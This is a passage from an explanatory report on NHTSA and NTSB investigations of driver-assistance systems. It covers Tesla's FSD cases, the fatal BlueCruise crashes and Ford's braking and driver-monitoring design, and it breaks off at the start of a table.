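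NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February for most of the answers, which was already past the agency's 120-day target for the whole evaluation, and until 9 March for vehicle data and video (NHTSA, 2026). Further memos dated 4 and 20 March moved the deadlines to 13 April for documents on tests and software changes and to 17 April for the last crash details. The agency also agreed that the documents on tests and changes would cover only FSD (Supervised), which could leave out Tesla's work on the Beta version, including its response to the 2023 recall.

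Tesla's substantive answers don't appear to be public. As of early December 2026, 14 months after the case began, it still seems to be a preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA has not announced a finding or a recall.

Later crashes may add to the evidence. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and that Tesla's data confirmed its driver assistance was on. The record doesn't specify whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, which matters because Tesla designed FSD to stop for stop signs, while basic Autopilot doesn't. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same ambiguity in three more fatal crashes, where redactions limit what the public can learn.

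NHTSA has closed one related investigation, into Actually Smart Summon, a feature that moves a parked car to its owner at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), the case covered about 2,585,000 cars equipped with FSD and involved minor property damage.

### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, where traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still daylight.

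The driver told police he had the self-driving software on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying the car reached 73 mph and that the pedal was still down after the impact.

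The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), largely supports Tesla's account. Published on 15 July, it states that the driver had engaged FSD but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver may therefore have been right that FSD was on, but the data indicate that he was controlling the speed.

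The data don't show why he pressed the pedal. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* cites court records showing that his phone had been used in May to search for "tesla fsd too timid". The search could suggest impatience with the system, but it was made weeks earlier and is weak evidence of his intent that evening. He might also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Police said he was not drunk.

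Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, Covering Katy News reports. The woman's family had already sued him and Tesla, alleging that the company's systems were defective and failed to prevent the crash, according to KPRC 2 (2026). Even if he pressed the pedal deliberately, a court could consider whether the car should have let him accelerate towards a house at that speed.

NHTSA has opened a special crash investigation into the Katy crash, one of 46 involving Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade, according to the Associated Press. About two dozen people have died in such cases, according to Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. On the evidence so far, the Katy crash adds little to either defect investigation, because visibility was good and the driver appears to have overridden the system. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable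 cause.

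## Do investigations cover other makers' highway systems?

Investigations can cover other makers' systems, but each defect investigation covers only the manufacturer, models, model years and system that NHTSA names when it opens the case. Besides Tesla's systems, the agency has investigated Ford's BlueCruise, a steering aid from the Vietnamese carmaker VinFast, and an add-on kit from the company Comma. Rivian and Mercedes-Benz have recalled driver-assistance software, apparently without a formal investigation. NHTSA does not appear to have investigated GM's Super Cruise, and GM does not appear to have recalled it.

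Crash reporting is much broader than defect investigation. The Standing General Order applies to every manufacturer and operator "named in and served with" it (NHTSA, 2021). These companies must report qualifying crashes whether or not anyone suspects a defect in their cars.

A recall binds only the manufacturer responsible for it, even when its competitors buy the same part. Volvo Trucks, Nova Bus, Mack and Gillig filed separate recalls over loose hardware in battery packs from the same supplier, according to NHTSA's list of investigations. Similarly, a Ford recall of BlueCruise would not require GM to change Super Cruise.

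### How NHTSA decides which vehicles to cover

NHTSA usually starts with the vehicles in the crashes or complaints it already knows about. Two fatal BlueCruise crashes prompted its Ford investigation. Both involved Mustang Mach-Es, so in April 2024 NHTSA limited its preliminary evaluation (PE24012) to model year 2021–2024 Mach-Es with BlueCruise. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA25001) in January 2025, it estimated that there were 129,222 of these vehicles.

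Ford told NHTSA that far more of its vehicles, 2,539,962 including Lincolns, have partial driving automation. Most have Lane Centering Assist, a hands-on system introduced in the 2019 model year. NHTSA found four more crashes in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane, and two of them involved models with Lane Centering Assist that were outside the investigation. The problem may therefore extend well beyond the Mach-E.

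Investigators can collect data on cars that are not under investigation, which they call peer vehicles. In its June 2025 letter to Ford, NHTSA added the 2025 Mach-E to the vehicles under investigation and defined the peers as all other Fords and Lincolns with BlueCruise. This peer group was smaller than the one in the agency's 2024 request, which also included cars with only Lane Centering Assist.

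The number of vehicles in a case often grows between stages, either because the manufacturer keeps selling affected cars or because investigators find the same fault in more models. The Autopilot case began with 765,000 Teslas built between 2014 and 2021, according to Autoblog (2021), and ended in a recall of just over two million. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Safety Issue Reported in VinFast Cars* reported around 3,118 vehicles at the start of the VinFast case, but the company recalled 6,314, including cars from the 2025 model year.

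A manufacturer can keep a recall small if engineers can trace the fault to one part or software version. Rivian recalled only 2025 vehicles running software older than a particular release. Mercedes limited a 2022 recall to certain models with a heated leather steering wheel, according to Justia's *MERCEDES BENZ E450 2021* (2022).

### What NHTSA asked twelve other manufacturers in 2021

In September 2021, a month after opening the Autopilot case, NHTSA wrote to twelve of Tesla's competitors. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA to Compare Tesla Autopilot to 12 Other OEMs' Systems* (2021) names them: BMW, Ford, GM, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Stellantis, Subaru, Toyota and Volkswagen.

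In its 13 September letter to GM, NHTSA (2021) first required the company to list every vehicle it had made with a Level 2 system and the miles each had driven with the system on. GM also had to hand over complaints, lawsuits and crash reports, including when the car last warned the driver to pay attention before each crash. Because the Tesla case began with parked emergency vehicles, NHTSA also asked about any software meant to detect them.

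Other questions concerned the design of the system:

- Where did GM intend drivers to use it, and how did it prevent them from using it elsewhere?
- How did the car judge attention, and how long could a driver go without showing any?
- What happened to a driver who ignored the warnings?
- If the driver steered or braked, which functions switched off, and which came back on by themselves?

The answers to the last question seem to have mattered most, because NHTSA later called Tesla an "industry outlier" partly over how Autosteer handled steering corrections. The agency had asked the other manufacturers for mileage, but that comparison concerned how the systems behave rather than how often they crash.

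A company that receives such a letter isn't under investigation. In its letter to GM, NHTSA named Tesla as the company under investigation and gave "comparative analysis" as its reason for writing. The letter's list of definitions doesn't include an alleged defect, while the list in the 2025 letter to Ford does. Toyota (2021) described the letter it received as a "peer" request in a case concerning Tesla. The wording can still be confusing, because NHTSA called GM's cars "subject vehicles", the same term it uses for cars it is investigating.

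The companies still had to answer, because NHTSA used the same legal power as in defect investigations. Toyota asked the agency to keep some of its answers and several attachments confidential. Such secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check how fair the comparison was.

A peer company can also be investigated later. Ford received one of the 2021 letters, and NHTSA opened the BlueCruise case less than three years later. The fatal crashes prompted that case, and nothing suggests that Ford's answers to the letter did.

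### Investigations and recalls by manufacturer

The table lists the main known cases, including recalls that began without an announced investigation.

| Manufacturer and system | Opened or announced | Vehicles | Alleged fault | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot and emergency braking | June 2016 | 43,781 | No braking for a crossing truck; inattentive drivers | Closed January 2017 without a defect finding |
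| Tesla Autopilot (PE21020, EA22002) | August 2021 | 765,000 at first; 2,031,220 recalled | Controls too weak to keep drivers attentive | Recalled December 2023; closed April 2024 |
| Tesla driver assistance, unexpected braking | February 2022 | 695,000 | Braking for no apparent reason | Closed June 2026 without a recall |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta | February 2023 | About 363,000 | Unsafe behaviour at junctions; poor response to speed limits | Recalled |
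| Tesla Autopilot recall remedy (RQ24009) | April 2024 | About 2.03 million | Recall may not have fixed the defect | No announced outcome |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, poor visibility (PE24031, EA26002) | October 2024 | 2,410,002 at first; now 3,203,754 | Failure to recognise a degraded camera view and warn the driver | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, traffic violations (PE25012) | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | Running red lights; entering opposing lanes | Preliminary evaluation |
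| Ford BlueCruise (PE24012, EA25001) | April 2024 | 129,222 at the 2025 upgrade | Collisions with stationary vehicles | Engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| VinFast VF 8 lane keeping (PE24025) | September 2024 | About 3,118 at first; 6,314 recalled | Steering inputs that are hard to override | Recalled August 2025; closed |
| Comma devices and openpilot (PE26007) | September 2026 | More than 30,000 users | Collisions with slow or stopped vehicles | Preliminary evaluation |
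| Rivian Highway Assist | September 2025 | 24,214 | Failure to identify a vehicle ahead | Recalled; 24,150 fixed |
| Mercedes hands-off detection | March 2022 | 8,396 | Car may not notice hands off the wheel | Recalled; 8,167 fixed |
| Mercedes Active Steering Assist | Reported February 2019 | About 6,200 | Steering may stay on with hands off the wheel | Recalled |

The VinFast case involved lane keep assist, which steers a car back when it drifts. This isn't partial driving automation unless the car also controls its speed, but a Level 2 system could have the same kind of fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V559* (2025), VinFast wrote that its driver assistance could steer in a way that was difficult to override in wide, sweeping turns. The company blamed the tuning of the steering forces and reported no related crashes or injuries in the United States.

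Comma's driver-assistance software, openpilot, runs on aftermarket devices that plug into other companies' vehicles. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reports that the system supports more than 325 models from 27 brands. NHTSA opened its investigation on 21 September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, thinks one of the crashes was probably a collision in Louisiana in February, when a RAV4 hit a stationary patrol car that had its warning lights on. Some drivers run versions of openpilot modified by other people, and NHTSA wants to know whether any of the crashes involved these versions. If so, it will be harder to hold Comma responsible for those crashes.

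Rivian recalled vehicles for a problem similar to the one in the Ford investigation. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company identified the defect after a 2025 R1S misclassified a slow vehicle and the driver failed to maintain control. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) shows that almost every affected vehicle now has the new software.

The two Mercedes recalls concerned the system that checks whether the driver is holding the wheel. In the earlier one, the car could keep steering for an extended period while the driver's hands were off the wheel, according to Automotive Fleet's *Mercedes Benz Recalls C-Class, S-Class* (2019). NHTSA's main criticism of Autopilot also concerned driver monitoring, but Tesla's wheel sensor generally detected hands as designed, whereas the Mercedes system malfunctioned.

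GM has recalled some 2025 Chevrolet Equinox EVs because adaptive cruise control could fail to apply the brakes, but according to Green Car Reports, the recall covers only cars without Super Cruise. It's less clear whether investigations cover systems from Nissan, Honda, Hyundai, Toyota and Stellantis. None of the ten newest investigations on NHTSA's list in early December 2026 concerned a Level 2 system, but the list has 4,194 entries. Small recalls that a manufacturer starts itself are also easy to miss, so a company's absence from the table doesn't prove its systems have a clean record.

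### Is Tesla singled out?

Tesla accounts for seven of the 13 entries, although Ford had more cars with partial automation (2.54 million) than the Autopilot recall covered (2.03 million). Based on those fleet sizes, Tesla had reported about 1,200 Level 2 incidents per million cars by the end of 2025, and Ford had reported 14. These rates are crude because both fleets changed over the period, but the gap is far too large for fleet size to explain.

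Differences in how much people use the systems could explain more of the gap. An owner may have Lane Centering Assist for years and rarely switch it on, while someone who pays for Full Self-Driving probably uses it often. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap this explains without comparable mileage for each company.

Tesla's better crash detection also inflates its total of reported crashes. Without the incidents Tesla found through telematics, its rate is about 200 per million cars, still roughly 15 times Ford's. Detection probably explains even less of the difference in investigations, because NHTSA doesn't need hundreds of reports to open one and opened the BlueCruise case after two crashes.

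Tesla's looser limits on where drivers can use its systems clearly matter in some cases, since a system that works only on motorways would have few opportunities to run a red light. But they can't explain the Autopilot crashes with emergency vehicles, which happened on the kind of highway the system was meant for. Ford's hands-on mode in the Mach-E also had no restriction on road type.

There is less evidence about the effect of names. NHTSA thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust, which is plausible, but investigators can't use crash records to separate the effect of a name from that of weak monitoring. Drivers can also rely too heavily on a system with a more modest name, as the NTSB found in the San Antonio BlueCruise crash.

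NHTSA doesn't seem to investigate Tesla on weaker evidence than it requires for other makers, as we might expect if it were biased against the company, as some of Tesla's defenders allege. Of the Tesla cases, the 2021 Autopilot investigation began with 11 crashes and the poor-visibility investigation with four, compared with five for Comma and two for Ford. For VinFast, a tiny company in the American market, NHTSA had 14 complaints and no confirmed related crash.

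NHTSA has also closed Tesla cases without a recall, including the first Autopilot investigation, the one into unexpected braking, and the one into Actually Smart Summon, Tesla's low-speed parking feature. It closed the Summon case in April 2026 because of "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", according to Electrek. The agency has opened Tesla investigations under Presidents Obama, Biden and Trump, so one administration's politics can't explain the pattern.

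Tesla's defenders could make a better case from how NHTSA chose which vehicles to investigate. The agency included every Tesla that has ever had Full Self-Driving activated, but left more than 2.4 million Fords with partial automation out of the BlueCruise case, even after finding two similar crashes among them. It may have a good reason, since a hands-on system could keep drivers more attentive than a hands-free one. Still, the choice looks inconsistent, and Ford drivers have more reason to worry about it than Tesla does.

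Rivian told owners that it had released the corrected software on 3 June 2025, three months before the 8 September date that NHTSA (2025) gives for the company's recall report. Rivian may have needed that time to decide that the fault was a safety defect. NHTSA publicly questioned Tesla about updates that Tesla had left out of the Autopilot recall, but it does not appear to have publicly questioned Rivian about the delay.

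These examples suggest NHTSA may treat other manufacturers too leniently in places. They don't weaken its evidence against Autopilot, which came largely from data Tesla's cars recorded before each crash.

### How to check a particular car

Owners can see which recall repairs their car still needs by entering its 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN) on NHTSA's recall search page. They can also call the agency's Vehicle Safety Hotline at 888-327-4236. If the remedy is a software update, they can compare the version on the car's screen with the one in the recall letter. For the Rivian recall, version 2025.18.30 and all later versions include the fix.

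An open investigation won't appear in a VIN search because NHTSA hasn't yet established a defect. Owners can find one by searching the agency's website by make, model and year, then reading the opening document. Coverage depends on the model year and equipment as well as the model. The Ford investigation doesn't cover a 2023 Mach-E without BlueCruise, or any other Ford model, even if it has BlueCruise. Later letters can change which vehicles are covered, as they did for the 2025 Mach-E.

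Whether an investigation covers a car can depend on the car's history. NHTSA defines its investigation into traffic violations as covering all Teslas "that have been equipped with" Full Self-Driving, so a car is still included after its owner cancels the subscription. A used-car buyer may need to ask the seller whether the car has ever had the system.

A VIN search also doesn't show devices an owner has added, so someone with a Comma device in a Toyota needs to look up the device itself. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes* lists the Comma three, 3X and four and openpilot as the products under investigation.

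## What did the fatal BlueCruise crashes show?

The two fatal crashes behind NHTSA's Ford investigation happened about a week apart in early 2024. In each, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stopped vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the car nor the driver braked or steered beforehand. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. The NTSB reconstructed both crashes in its March 2026 report, where it listed the drivers' failure to respond first among the causes but also criticised Ford's design.

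### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling east on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, above the 70 mph limit, hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The Honda overturned and its driver died. The Mach-E driver had minor injuries.

An alert driver should have been able to avoid this crash. The weather was clear, the road was dry and street lamps lit all the lanes. The Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda's position for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, though neither the Ford driver nor a witness remembered seeing any. The witness, who was driving ahead of the Ford without cruise control, came upon the Honda suddenly and changed lanes in time.

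The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station and spent most of the last five seconds looking at the navigation screen. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all". Officers found no sign that he had been drinking. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so inexperience doesn't explain the crash either.

The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. That may be why he had stopped in a traffic lane, but investigators couldn't determine the reason.

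The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed as contributing factors the Honda's position in the lane and the inability of the Ford's systems, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda.

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. According to the police report, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and both cars then struck a passing Corolla. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

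The Ford driver, who was 23, told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode and that she had been doing no more than 64 mph. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at the time of the crash as 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital test taken three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Another test found cannabis, but nobody had documented when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her condition while driving. She was probably also looking at a phone held in line with the road.

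She had less time to react than the driver in San Antonio. A bend and a slight crest limited the view to about 524 feet, which takes five seconds to cover at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45 mph. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may also have hidden the stopped cars for part of that time, before its driver swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's recording is too short to show when the Genesis moved out of the way. The NTSB still thought that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to start avoiding the Elantra.

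The board concluded that this crash happened because the Ford driver failed to respond. It attributed that failure to impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. It found that her speed also contributed, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise, which let the car travel 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

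The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence against BlueCruise than the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio driver was apparently sober, knew the system and had a long, clear view, whereas the Philadelphia driver, who was drunk and had a phone, might have hit the Elantra in any car. But the best technical evidence comes from the Philadelphia crash, because the main BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the San Antonio one.

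### Why the cars did not brake

Three functions could have responded to the stopped vehicles: adaptive cruise control, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

At speeds above 65 mph, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. That includes a car that had stopped before it came into range, but not one that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it. At 72 and 75 mph, then, the cruise control would have held its speed even if the sensors had detected the stopped vehicles perfectly.

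The other two functions, collision warning and emergency braking, have no such cut-off for vehicles, but they depend on how confident the system is that an object is a real hazard. The system rates this confidence from 0 to 5 by combining camera and radar data, and emergency braking requires a 5. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but a bridge or an overpass can make it falsely detect a stationary object, so manufacturers are reluctant to brake hard on a radar signal alone. The collision warning requires less confidence because a false warning does less harm than false braking.

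In Philadelphia, the main BlueCruise module recorded the vehicle that the system had identified as being ahead in the Ford's path:

| Time before impact | What the module recorded | Confidence (5 needed for emergency braking) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 233 feet ahead, about 15 feet to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead | 0 |
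| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 26 feet ahead | 0 |
| Impact | A request for a collision warning, made within the last 0.2 seconds | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. Two seconds before impact, the stopped Elantra was only about 209 feet away, so the system was following a moving car beyond the one it was about to hit. Distance alone therefore can't explain why the system failed to detect the Elantra.

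The camera detected no threat even when the system registered the Elantra, so the NTSB thinks the detection probably came from radar. Investigators don't know whether the collision warning reached the driver, but it would have come too late to help her.

These figures make it harder to blame the crash on Ford setting its thresholds too cautiously. Even if the car had braked at full force as soon as it registered the Elantra, it would have lost less than 9 mph in 0.4 seconds and still hit the Elantra at over 60 mph. Removing the cruise control's speed cut-off would also have made little difference if the system had nothing to respond to before then. However, the module saves data on only one vehicle at a time, so the sensors may have picked up some earlier trace of the Elantra that it didn't keep.

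In San Antonio, the cut-off may have mattered more. The Ford approached the Honda on a straight, lit road with no other vehicle directly in front of it, which should have made the Honda easier to detect. But without a recording, nobody can tell whether the system detected the Honda and ignored it or never detected it.

### Ford's reason, and what the manual left out

Ford defends the cut-off by pointing to the danger of needless braking. A fast car has to identify obstacles at long range to stop in time, and false detections are more likely at that distance. Ford told the NTSB that it balances the danger of needless braking against that of not braking, and that it believes its approach is consistent with the rest of the industry.

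Ford had choices other than braking for every doubtful object, so the danger, though real, doesn't settle whether the design was reasonable. Ford could have capped hands-free driving at the speed where the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles. Customers would have disliked that on a 70 mph highway, and a car moving more slowly than the traffic around it creates some risk. A less disruptive option was to tell drivers about the cruise control's limit.

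The owner's manual omitted the limit, and its description of emergency braking was even more misleading. It stated that the system's detection of vehicles, including stationary ones, worked from 3 mph to the car's top speed. It also cautioned that performance could suffer at night, particularly with vehicles whose tail lights were off. Ford told investigators much more bluntly how little to expect of emergency braking in conditions like those of the two crashes.

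A more detailed manual might not have saved anyone, since the San Antonio driver seemed to understand BlueCruise and looked away anyway. But drivers who know that their car, when traveling at 70 mph, won't brake for a stopped vehicle at least have a specific reason to keep watching the road.

Safety ratings couldn't have alerted buyers either. When Ford built these cars, American tests of emergency braking against a stopped vehicle were run at up to 25 mph, and those by Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests. Euro NCAP has since begun testing how adaptive cruise control alone responds to a stationary vehicle, at up to about 81 mph. The American rating programmes still don't test this.

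### The design choices the NTSB criticised and praised

BlueCruise could operate well beyond the speeds at which anyone had tested the Mach-E's emergency braking:

| Speed | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | Top speed of the American emergency-braking tests against a stopped car when Ford built these vehicles |
| About 50 mph | Top speed of the equivalent European tests |
| 65 mph (62 mph according to NHTSA) | Point at which cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles |
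| 72.4 and 74.7 mph | Impact speeds in Philadelphia and San Antonio |
| 80 mph | Top speed of hands-free BlueCruise |
| 113 mph | Highest cruise speed in the hands-required mode |

The NTSB called the 113 mph limit "clearly excessive", although the limit played no part in either crash. Its more important criticism was of Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. The car gets the posted limit from its map and from road signs its camera reads, and uses the signs if the two disagree. In the Philadelphia work zone, the map still had the old 55 mph limit, but clearly visible signs showed 45. The car therefore had the equipment to recognise the lower limit.

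Ford made this function optional, even when BlueCruise was on. The cars don't record whether drivers used it, but investigators could work out that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 45 mph zone. Drivers can set the function to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, so it would have held the Ford to 65 mph at most.

That tolerance would have undone much of the benefit. At 65 mph the Ford would have been at the cruise control's cut-off, or above it if NHTSA's figure is correct. At 45 mph it would have been below the cut-off, and the driver would have had three more seconds to see the Elantra. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to help at that speed. A stricter speed limit has the clearest evidence behind it of all the changes the NTSB considered for Philadelphia.

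Ford also let drivers use hands-free mode in work zones. Closed or narrowed lanes typically switch it off, but a lower speed limit doesn't. The Philadelphia lanes were 11 feet wide instead of the usual 12, which was still wide enough for BlueCruise. Without banning BlueCruise from every work zone, Ford could have reduced the system's maximum speed in work zones or made the car warn inattentive drivers sooner.

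The board also objected that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done this, so it didn't contribute to the crashes. It is still hard to see why Ford allowed it, since a driver who isn't working the pedals is more likely to need the backup. In its press release, the NTSB (2026) attributed this to the lack of federal performance standards, but Ford could have kept emergency braking on without one.

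The NTSB praised BlueCruise for having the car itself restrict hands-free mode to mapped highways, a kind of safeguard the board had recommended to other manufacturers after the fatal Tesla crash in Williston. It also considered Ford's driver-facing camera an improvement on relying only on a steering-wheel sensor, and it approved of letting drivers make small steering corrections without switching the system off.

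The highway restriction worked as Ford intended, because both crashes happened on approved roads. It keeps hands-free drivers away from junctions and most crossing traffic, but cars also break down on highways, where other vehicles approach them at much higher speeds.

### What the new braking standard would change

In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. At speeds up to 62 mph, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it, including a stationary one. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much the car must slow down. According to the NTSB, these requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights.

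The NTSB illustrated what this could mean at the San Antonio car's speed. A car travelling at 62 mph covers about 91 feet per second. If it brakes at 1 g, about as hard as a car like the Mach-E can on a dry road, it needs roughly 128 feet to stop. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force, which adds about 18 feet, so the car must start braking at least 146 feet from the obstacle.

Now suppose the same car is doing 74 mph and starts braking at the same point. It is only 12 mph faster, but it hits the obstacle at about 39 mph. This happens because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed, and braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount of energy. As a rough calculation, 74 squared minus 62 squared is 1,632, and the square root of that is about 40, close to the NTSB's more careful figure.

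The NTSB cites research that puts the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. At the lower speed, the Honda driver in San Antonio might well have survived. These figures don't apply to the Prius driver in Philadelphia, who was on foot.

The standard doesn't guarantee this result. At 74 mph, 146 feet is about 1.3 seconds before impact, and a system that activated much later could still comply. In Philadelphia, the Ford registered the Elantra at 49 feet, a third of the distance in the example. So the NTSB was a little generous in finding that the standard addresses the circumstances of both crashes. Manufacturers will probably need better sensors to meet the 62 mph requirement, and those should help at higher speeds too, but the rule doesn't require any particular reduction at those speeds.

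FMVSS 127 also sets no requirements for adaptive cruise control. Ford could comply and still sell a system that doesn't slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph, with emergency braking as the only automatic defence.

Most new vehicles must comply by 1 September 2029. NHTSA made small amendments to the standard in November 2024, then postponed their effective date in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025). The 2029 deadline is separate, but it is also uncertain. In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in April that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

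### Ford's reply and NHTSA's investigation

Ford responded to the NTSB's findings by stressing that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The company promised to seriously consider the recommendations.

Ford's statement is fair with regard to broken parts. The NTSB found no pre-crash mechanical defect in either car, and the Philadelphia data shows no sign of a failed sensor. But the board listed the performance or design of Ford's systems as a contributing factor in both crashes. NHTSA is responsible for deciding whether the design amounts to a safety defect.

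By January 2025, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA25001), it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash incident reports involving BlueCruise and Ford's other partial automation. Only four of the crashes fit the pattern of a BlueCruise-equipped Mach-E hitting something in its lane, and apart from the two fatal ones, none had recorded injuries.

The reports without a crash may be more revealing. NHTSA noticed a trend of complaints that adaptive cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle. Drivers often hadn't expected this, and avoided a collision only because they braked hard or the car's emergency braking activated. These drivers were evidently attentive enough to notice and complain, so the problem isn't limited to drivers who are drunk or looking at a screen. However, NHTSA doesn't give a count for this trend, and some of the reports concern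 slow vehicles or hands-on driving.

The agency concluded from this evidence that the system's limits in detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions and in several near misses. It planned to test vehicles, and in June 2025 it sent Ford its long request for data and design records.

As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case, asked Ford for a recall or announced one. The investigation has been at this stage for nearly 23 months, and the target is 12. The delay matters because the NTSB's two recommendations to Ford, one on driver monitoring and one on speed control and emergency braking, cover only new vehicles. Unless Ford acts voluntarily, owners of the roughly 129,000 Mach-Es under investigation will have to wait for NHTSA to act.

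## How well do driver-monitoring systems keep drivers attentive?

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the Ford's monitoring system rated the driver as attentive, although he spent four of those seconds looking at the navigation screen. The weakness was in Ford's rules for when to warn him, since the camera had tracked his eyes well enough. Studies of other cars suggest that drivers respond to warnings but soon learn what the system requires, which can be much less than watching the road.

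### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor detects a driver's hands by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel, so it can miss a resting hand or mistake a knee for a hand. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed people driving Teslas that used this method. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports that drivers already had a hand on the wheel before 52% of the mildest alerts, but hadn't moved the wheel enough for the sensor to register it. Other drivers silenced alerts by nudging the wheel with a knee.

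Even a perfect torque sensor could not detect where the driver is looking, and it would provide little information about what the driver is doing between nudges of the wheel. Before the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB.

A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Software estimates where the driver is looking from the eyes and head, then checks whether that is the road. But a driver can face the road while thinking about something else, or see a hazard and assume the car will deal with it. Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so all of them have to infer attention from behaviour.

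Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work while BlueCruise is steering.

### How Ford's system decides to warn

The Mach-E's monitoring works in this order while BlueCruise is on:

1. The camera system assigns the driver's gaze to a zone. Only the front windshield counts as attentive. The side windows, instrument panel, centre screen and footwells all count as looking away.
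2. After five continuous seconds of looking away, the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the car displays the warning alone and adds the chime three seconds later.
3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, with a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel.
4. If that fails too, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it can see the lane markings and has no vehicle ahead, or stops completely if it can't see the markings.

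The timer returns to zero whenever the camera detects a forward gaze of at least 0.2 seconds. (Ford requires a longer look in some cases, such as after an alert for looking at the floor, but told the NTSB that these are unusual.)

The escalation is sensible for a driver who has fallen asleep or is engrossed in a phone on their lap. The reset is much harder to defend, because under these rules a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and look up for 0.2 without ever getting a warning, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

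### The San Antonio driver's last five seconds

The monitoring module saved the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second. The table applies Ford's timer to that record:

| Where the driver looked | For how long | Timer at the end of the glance |
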